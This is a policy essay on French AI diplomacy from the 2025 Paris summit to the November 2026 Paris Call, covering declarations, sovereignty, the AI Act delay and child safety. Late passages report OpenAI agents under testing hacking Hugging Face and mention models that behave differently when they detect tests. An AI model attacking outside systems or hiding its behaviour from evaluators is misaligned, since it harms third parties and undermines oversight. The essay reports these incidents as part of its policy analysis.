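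CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate change of message, from safety and risk management at the earlier summits to optimism and AI adoption at the Paris summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, put it more diplomatically, calling Paris the "third Summit on AI safety" and saying that the previous summits had laid the groundwork while this one was about action (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

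The Paris summit could have followed up on the safety commitments companies made in Seoul. Those companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the leaders met, but Mistral, the French signatory, did not. A host who wanted to concentrate on safety could have asked each company to present its framework on stage and compared the thresholds at which each would stop. This would have required no money or new agreement, but it would have embarrassed Mistral, the company France most wanted to promote.

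### INESIA

On 31 January, shortly before the summit, the French government announced a new public body to evaluate AI, the *Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (INESIA). The government asked it to analyse systemic risks to national security, help the authorities apply AI regulation, and evaluate how well and how reliably models work.

INESIA is a partnership of existing organisations and has no legal identity of its own. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise department run it together. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national laboratory for measurement and testing, and a government team that analyses digital platforms.

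This arrangement spared the government a year of recruiting, because the measurement laboratory already knew how to test products and the cybersecurity agency knew how attackers work. The national-security task could also cover serious misuse, including help with weapons. But the government did not announce a separate budget, while Britain had started its own effort in 2023 with £100 million. A partnership of agencies that have other work may also struggle to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company.

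INESIA also had no power to make a developer hand over a model or delay its release. In the EU, the Commission mainly holds the powers over general-purpose models. The institute could advise the Commission, test openly available models and work with willing companies. France therefore gained technical expertise it would need for any rules on catastrophic risk, but no new means of enforcing them.

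### What the Paris declaration contains

The declaration's full title is *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its six priorities are wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, better work, sustainability and international cooperation. "Safe" and "secure" appear in the second priority, alongside "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical".

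In the declaration's paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". In practice that means disinformation, the only danger the paragraph identifies. The signatories did not repeat what governments had agreed at the earlier summits about AI's dangers. Santucci (2025), in *Paris AI Action Summit*, regretted that major countries had failed to acknowledge the legacy of those meetings, which is not quite right, since the signatories praised them.

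| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | No mention |
| Particular concerns | Biotechnology, cybersecurity, disinformation | Disinformation |
| Loss of control | Named as a source of danger | No mention |
| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, with no legal force | The voluntary promises made earlier, which the signatories "note" |
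| Scientific work | A network for research on the safety of frontier AI | The UN's planned scientific panel on AI |
| States that joined | 28 | 58 |

Neither declaration is binding, and a government could still say it stood by Bletchley despite what the Paris declaration left out. But these documents matter mostly because officials quote them later, when they ask a finance ministry for money or another government for cooperation. An official who wanted to quote the missing language in 2025 had to go back to the Bletchley declaration.

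The Paris signatories also made some progress on energy and governance. They discussed AI's energy use, which was a first for these summits according to a statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. They also supported the planned UN panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel could eventually do what Macron had wanted since 2018, and it would belong to every UN member state, unlike the Bletchley process.

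A note at the top of the declaration's text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI, so the declaration could not provide Macron's whole framework against destruction. That week, France and some two dozen other governments endorsed a separate declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI, consistent with Macron's opposition to autonomous weapons in 2018.

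### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatories vary. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that around a hundred countries backed the declaration, but it seems to confuse participants with signatories. Santucci gives 61. The list in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* has 58 states, followed by international bodies such as UNESCO, the UN and the European Commission. Counting those three as countries gives 61. The list also includes universities and campaign groups, but only one AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

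China and India signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Tech Policy Press notes that this was the first time either had not signed such a statement since the summits began. Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the Élysée's list of signatories as well.

In the reported parts of his speech, Vance did not explain why the United States refused to sign the declaration. His attack on excessive regulation does not fully explain the refusal, because the declaration sets no binding rules. The American government may have objected to the role of the UN, or to words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable", which the Trump administration was removing from its own policies. These are guesses, but they fit the text better than a fear of regulation does.

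According to Hallam, Keir Starmer's spokesman said Britain did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions" about national security, though he did not say which questions. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This makes the security objection more credible, although Starmer also had an obvious interest in not isolating a new American president.

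Neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration. Britain found it too weak on security, while Vance complained about too much regulation. A stronger text might have won over the British, but it would probably have pushed the Americans further away.

### The safety critics

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), he thought its central subjects should have included the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI and the fast-approaching economic changes. In his statement, he expected AI systems to have abilities comparable to "a country of geniuses" as early as 2026 or 2027. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety plans and to help measure risks such as biological weapons and AI that acts on its own.

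Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI, as well as safety measures. If they need to keep that lead, China's signature on the declaration matters much less. Anthropic sells advanced American models, so it gains from policies that hold Chinese ones back. This does not weaken his argument for testing, which would burden Anthropic too.

Bengio also thought leaders had missed a chance to take major risks seriously. He had no comparable product to sell, and the report he had just overseen gave his criticism a firmer basis. However, the report also found deep disagreement about loss of control, so it supports paying more attention to severe risks but not concluding that disaster is likely.

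The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. CSIS reports that the institute urged countries not to sign the declaration. This was risky because governments that refused for the institute's reasons would have looked the same as governments that refused because they wanted no rules at all. The second group included the United States, where most of the leading AI companies were based.

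Some French observers, such as cafetech in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, complained instead that the Élysée had turned the summit into a vast promotion of France, although its official purpose was to strengthen international action for the public interest. This complaint is compatible with the safety criticism, because a host who wants to attract the builders of powerful models has a reason not to dwell on the risks with them.

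### Do the organisers' replies answer them?

The organisers had at least three replies. Bouverot had said beforehand that she did not want the whole summit to be about risks, because the opportunities were real too. In a note of 7 February, the Élysée (2025) presented the summit as building on the British and Korean ones and expected almost a hundred countries to take part.

Their first reply is that a wider agenda brought in more countries. Twice as many states signed in Paris as at Bletchley, which has some value even for catastrophic risk, because an epidemic can spread to countries without AI laboratories. But Sunak had invited few countries, so the increase may owe as much to the invitations as to the agenda. China, India, Kenya and Nigeria had all accepted the Bletchley text with its warning of catastrophe, so such a warning did not have to drive them away. The United States and the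 United Kingdom, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, did not sign in Paris, and for rules on the most powerful models they mattered more than the thirty or so countries that joined.

The second reply, that present harms matter, is true but does not answer the criticism, because a declaration can address both present harms and severe risk. The Bletchley Declaration covers bias, privacy and deceptive content as well as catastrophic harm, and the Paris signatories could have added two sentences on severe risk without removing anything about work or energy. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cared a great deal about inequality between countries and still asked governments and technology leaders for "global guardrails" in his speech to the summit, published by the United Nations. Limited time on stage is a better excuse for leaving severe risk out of speeches and panels,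 but it does not apply to the declaration's text.

A stronger version of this reply is that if dangerous AI is decades away, governments can reasonably deal with existing harms first and return to the others when they understand them better. The experts' disagreement about loss of control gives this view some support. The argument is much less persuasive for misuse, because the experts had found early signs of dangerous abilities in existing systems. Waiting also leaves governments less time to prepare. Agreeing a treaty or building a competent testing institute takes years, and Hassabis expected human-level AI in about five years.

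The third and strongest reply is that safety work continued elsewhere. Bengio's experts had published their report, INESIA had just been founded, and the public testing institutes kept working together. This technical work probably does more for safety than a paragraph in a declaration. But experts cannot decide what happens when a model fails a test. At Bletchley, participants had agreed to discuss again in Seoul and Paris whether to give companies' promises a legal basis. That decision belongs to governments, and the Paris declaration made no progress on it.

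A month later, Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the summit had been an immense success and a moment of collective pride. She said France needed more of that mobilisation to succeed in AI. The summit may well have deserved the praise as an event to attract investors and talent, but Amodei's and Bengio's objections were about other matters.

Macron could have given a better answer than any of these. The AI Act's first bans had taken effect on 2 February, and its duties on systemic risk would follow in August. No other major economy had a comparable law on catastrophic risk. He could have told the critics that Europe was already turning the Bletchley warning into binding rules, and told Vance that these were the rules he meant. But his government had spent the autumn of 2023 trying to keep such duties out of the law.

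## Sovereignty, children and frontier risk after the summit, 2025 to 2026

For more than a year after the Paris summit, Macron's most widely reported remarks on AI were about European industry and children's lives online. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, he also spoke about people losing control of AI and called for independent testing of powerful models before release. This went further than what he had supported during the AI Act negotiations. He kept urging faster adoption and more investment throughout.

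### The Mistral–Nvidia partnership

At VivaTech on 11 June 2025, Mistral and Nvidia announced a cloud service called Mistral Compute. Computer Weekly reports that it was due to open in early 2026 as a European alternative to Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Until then, Mistral had only developed models. Macron called the partnership "our fight for sovereignty, for strategic autonomy". He had also phoned the heads of large French companies to win their backing, according to PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership*.

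If a hospital runs a French model on Amazon's servers, American authorities can obtain a court order for the data under a 2018 US law, even if the servers are near Paris. Mistral Compute, a French cloud service, would address this problem by replacing Amazon, but it still uses Nvidia's processors. The US government controls exports of Nvidia's best chips, and in January 2025 Joe Biden's administration announced limits on sales to 17 of the 27 EU countries. France was not one of them, and Donald Trump's administration dropped the limits in May, but a later administration could bring them back.

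Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the fair that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025)). If most of the new machines use Nvidia's chips, this growth will also make Europe more dependent on one American supplier.

### Berlin and the Adopt AI summit

France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Macron said that Europe did not want to be a client of American or Chinese companies and called this "a refusal of being a vassal", according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah (2025). Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had an outage that day. Macron cited the outage as a reason to agree on security measures at European level (heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*).

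Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also promised to ease the rules for the digital sector. AFP's summary of the promise, published by SpaceDaily as *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025), does not name a particular law.

A week later, Macron gave more detail at Adopt AI, a business event at the Grand Palais. "We have to stop being naïve," he said, and set out three priorities for Europe, as Science|Business reports.

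- *Simplification.* He wanted a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules that would apply across the EU alongside the 27 national ones, and a single digital market that worked in practice.
- *Investment.* France and Germany would seek EU permission to subsidise a joint AI project, and he wanted "much more" money for chips and quantum computing.
- *Protection.* He wanted the EU to consider sovereignty when choosing sites for its planned AI "gigafactories", and European suppliers to have an advantage in public purchasing.

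He also wanted people to use AI much more. The French government planned for all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of very small ones to use it by 2030. To help, it would send out 300 "AI ambassadors" and train 50,000 public officials, according to News' *Macron calls for 'massive' acceleration of AI adoption in France, Europe* (2025). Macron argued that faster adoption would help European AI companies grow. It could also hold them back, because firms in a hurry often buy the best-known product, which in 2025 was usually American.

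Anne Bouverot, his special envoy for AI, told the same audience that people's fears about AI had once been "broad and almost science fiction-like" but were now more focused, and she listed democracy, disinformation and jobs (Science|Business). Her list did not include loss of control, a fear that Macron called well founded less than a year later.

### What European preference would mean

Public buyers in the EU must normally open large contracts to competition and treat bidders equally. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has also opened many of these contracts to American companies, though not to Chinese ones. A French ministry therefore usually can't reject a bid just because the bidder is American. A general European preference would require a change in EU law, and might also mean a dispute or a new agreement with Washington.

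A preference could work in several ways. Suppose a hospital wants software to write up consultations. An American company offers it for €1 million and a European company offers an equally good product for €1.15 million. Today the American company should win. With a 20% price preference, the hospital would treat the American bid as €1.2 million, choose the European one and pay €150,000 more. The law could also exclude foreign bidders, or require that foreign governments be unable to compel a supplier to hand over data. France already applies this last kind of requirement to some sensitive state data.

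Macron said there was "a US preference" in America and "a Chinese exclusivity" in China, whereas the EU had "a non-European preference de facto". The first claim is partly right, because American federal agencies add a percentage to the price of foreign goods but waive this for many purchases from countries that share a trade agreement with the US. The last claim is rhetorical, since no European rule favours foreign suppliers. American cloud companies win contracts mainly because their products are good, officials already know them and switching is expensive.

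Macron asked large private companies to adopt a European solution when an "existing, competitive" one was available. If public buyers followed the same condition, the preference would be mild and would matter mostly when a European product was about as good as its rivals.

Legislators would also have to define "European". Mistral has American investors, and its shareholders now include ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Its cloud service runs on Nvidia processors. If the rule covered chips, hardly any large AI service would qualify, but if it depended only on where a company was registered, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary might qualify.

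A government could also use public purchasing to promote safety by refusing to buy any advanced model, French or foreign, that had not passed independent tests. This would give developers a commercial reason to have their models tested. The criteria Macron proposed at Adopt AI, however, were about sovereignty.

### The delay to the AI Act

The day after the Berlin summit, the European Commission proposed postponing part of the AI Act. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

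| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay is consistent with Macron's statement to CNN in February 2025 that Europe should reassess, postpone or cancel rules that damaged its competitiveness. But the examples of simplification that Science|Business reports from Adopt AI concern company law and the single market, so they are not a request for this timetable.

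It also fits poorly with what he wanted in 2023, when his government accepted duties for risky uses of AI but opposed binding duties for the underlying models. The EU has now postponed the rules on risky uses, while the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Children, social media and chatbots

On 10 June 2025, the day before VivaTech, a pupil stabbed a school assistant to death in Nogent, in eastern France. In response, Macron said on France 2 that evening that France would ban social media for children under 15 if the EU did not act within months. A single attack can't show that social media make children violent.

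He took the subject to an international audience at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said one priority of France's G7 presidency that year would be "children's protection against AI and digital-related abuse", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026). He urged India to join France and other countries in setting an age limit of 15. "Protecting children is not regulation, but civilisation," he said, as quoted in Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media*. Earlier that week he had called the platforms' free-speech arguments "pure bullshit".

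His main argument in Delhi was that children should not meet online "what is legally forbidden in the real world" (Bloomberg Government). This principle does not depend on the disputed evidence about the effects of social media. Many studies find that teenagers who use social media heavily are more often depressed, but the average link is small, and unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. Macron's principle is a good argument for keeping pornography away from a twelve-year-old, since a shop could not sell it to her, but a weaker one for banning children from social media completely, because most of what she would see there is legal for her offline.

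An age limit on social networks also does little to protect children from chatbots. A child can confide in a chatbot with no one else present, and the danger comes from its answers over weeks of conversation. They might encourage self-harm or make a lonely child less willing to talk to anyone else. Developers can test for this by simulating such conversations, and regulators can require the tests.

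On 10 November 2026, the Élysée published a charter on safer AI for children, the *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). Judging by its headings, signatories support independent research, and two annexes set out how to organise a research programme, evaluate systems and communicate the results.

After France's top court blocked an earlier measure on children's social media use, Macron said on 1 December 2026 that France could still ban social media for children under 13 and restrict it for those aged 13 to 15 before he left office in May (Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*).

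Macron was ready for France to act before other countries on children, but he usually asked for global rules first on powerful AI models. This may be partly for commercial reasons, since a strict law on social networks, like the rules he wanted in 2018, would fall mostly on foreign companies. Voters also see the effects of social media in their own homes. In Delhi he presented strict rules as compatible with growth, saying that Europe was "a space for innovation and investment, but it is a safe space" (B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026)).

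### Washington cuts off Anthropic's foreign users

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most powerful models, citing a risk to national security. The order also applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Mediafax's *Războiul IA a început deja*, a Romanian report based on AFP. French politicians from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the far right said the order proved that France needed its own AI. Édouard Philippe, Macron's first prime minister, pointed out that Europe controlled neither the models nor the computing power.

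At an Élysée reception for VivaTech's tenth anniversary, Macron argued for a strategy of independence backed by European preference, according to Mediafax's *Emmanuel Macron îi ironizează pe cei care vin în salvarea inteligenței artificiale*, which cites *Le Figaro*. He said people everywhere had to buy and build European because the Americans and the Chinese protected their own industries too.

The order greatly strengthened his case. He had warned since 2018 that Europe might have to accept other people's choices about AI, and now a foreign government had cut off European users without consulting anyone in Europe. It used export controls, which Washington can also apply to Nvidia's chips. A French company that switched from Anthropic to Mistral would avoid another order like the one in June, but would still be exposed to an order on processors.

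The order had a second implication, which does not come up in the remarks Mediafax quotes. If the American government was right that these models endangered national security, an equally capable European model would be dangerous too. France would need to test it and protect it from theft, whoever owned it.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said he agreed that this was necessary.

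News searches turn up no statement in which Macron names the attack or responds to Amodei's proposal. They could easily miss a sentence in a long speech, so this does not show that he had no view.

Macron's finance minister, Roland Lescure, was openly suspicious of calls to slow AI development. Lescure, who had praised the launch of the AI strategy as a committee chairman in 2018, told Reuters that the calls came from leading companies that wanted everyone behind them to slow down. He wanted France and Europe to speed up so that they could lead and manage the risks themselves (Politis' *Οι εκκλήσεις για επιβράδυνση της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης εξυπηρετούν τις αμερικανικές εταιρείες*). Lescure was right that a general freeze would suit the leaders, but this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. A slowdown could also apply only to the most capable models, which would leave European companies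 free to catch up. Speeding up carries its own risk, because a company trying to close a gap quickly has less time for tests.

Macron called for stronger international regulation at the G7 summit in Évian in June. In September, in a speech at the Élysée during a visit by Pope Leo XIV, he proposed an international organisation to prevent a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models. He also wanted people to keep control over how the technology developed, according to Taralej's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report. These aims can conflict, because spreading powerful models among more countries reduces the power of any one country but also means more people have to prevent accidents and theft. An organisation that limited who controlled AI would need power over governments and companies, unlike the scientific panel he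 proposed in 2018, which would only have assessed the technology.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose name recalls his 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. In a post that day he wrote that AI posed real risks to "notre sécurité collective" (our collective security), and added "on l'a déjà vu" (we have already seen it). He may have meant the summer's hacking incidents, but he did not name any.

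Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The signatories included both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked.

The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Developers also agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways of shutting down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In its communiqué, the French presidency added that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results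 should go in a public directory (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)).

| | Paris declaration, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States that signed | 58 | 6 |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Loss of control | No mention | A subject for evaluations |
| New promises by developers | None | Independent tests, alerts, shutdown mechanisms |
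| Penalties | None | None |

Macron got a much more specific text this time, but far fewer governments backed it. For rules on the most powerful models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures matter more than those of many countries without a large AI developer. But Google and Meta stayed out, and so did the governments of the two leading AI powers. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his country did not sign. Britain and Japan also took part but are not among the six. Macron therefore overstated the agreement when he claimed in his post that "everyone" had made commitments.

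CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, and the call sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc). The French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. If a company found that its new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it would be expected to share a warning, but no common threshold would require it to stop. In Seoul in 2024, each company had at least promised to define its own threshold.

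The shutdown promise is also harder for Mistral to keep than for OpenAI, because Mistral cannot switch off the copies of its open models that people have already downloaded.

Macron wrote that one of his three priorities was to "responsabiliser" the developers of models. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates this as "holding those who develop models accountable", which suggests courts and fines. The French verb can also mean encouraging people to behave responsibly, which is closer to what the companies signed.

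### Testing AI "like toys"

In video clips circulating in mid-November 2026, Macron said that people were increasingly and justifiably worried about humans losing control of AI, and that an auditor should check and certify models beforehand, roughly as happens with toys (Focus' *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*, a Ukrainian report in Russian). In an interview with *Politico* broadcast on 1 December, he proposed international requirements for developers and independent tests before release. He thought governments should take the lead and discuss common safety standards with the United States and China (Kommersant's *Макрон*).

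Both accounts are translations, so they are reliable for the proposal but less so for Macron's wording. The proposal differs considerably from his position in November 2023, when he wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. Certification before release would regulate the technology directly. It would also be stricter than the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to test them but not to wait for an outside body's approval. It would apply to Mistral, since Macron called the company one of the few in the world building frontier models in the same clips.

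The comparison with toys is weaker than it sounds. Under EU law, most toy makers check their own products against published standards and attach the safety mark themselves. An outside laboratory has to examine a toy mainly when no suitable standard covers it. Toy makers also know what to look for, such as small parts or lead in the paint. Nobody has an equally dependable test for whether an AI system will escape its operators' control, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Medicines would be a better comparison for what Macron seems to want, because they need a regulator's approval before sale.

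Certification before release would also come too late for some accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their developer was still testing them. To prevent such attacks, rules would have to cover how companies isolate and monitor powerful systems inside their own laboratories.

*Politico* also asked whether Altman should be personally liable for incidents involving AI agents. "No. First, it should be the companies," Macron answered, adding that Altman was among those willing to discuss "serious regulation" (Hindustan Times). Company liability works well when a business is hacked, because the business can show its losses and a large developer can pay them. But no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a developer take the full danger of a catastrophe into account. That is a good reason to combine liability with tests,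 as Macron did.

### "Accélération permanente"

Two days after the interview, Macron returned to Adopt AI and defended "accélération permanente" (permanent acceleration). He said Europe had "no other choice" than to be in the race, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). He was more candid than before about chips, admitting that progress was very difficult without Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's best processors. He had told *Politico* that Europe's dependence on Nvidia was "very, very high". He proposed signing long-term contracts, persuading the leading companies to build in France, and supporting European chip firms such as STMicroelectronics and SiPearl. The first two measures would make supplies more secure but would not make Europe independent.

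He also warned companies that replacing junior staff with language models would be a "bêtise", a stupid mistake. A firm that hires no beginners will eventually run short of experienced people. But each firm can hope to recruit workers its competitors have trained, so a president's advice may not change what companies do.

Permanent acceleration is compatible with certification before release if it means wider use of tested systems, and most of what Macron said at Adopt AI was about adoption, energy and finance. The two would conflict if, for example, a European developer had a new model ready but testing would take another three months. Macron told *Politico* that Europe needed its own frontier model and could not accept depending on American or Chinese ones. It is unclear from that week's reports whether he would let an examiner delay such a model's release.
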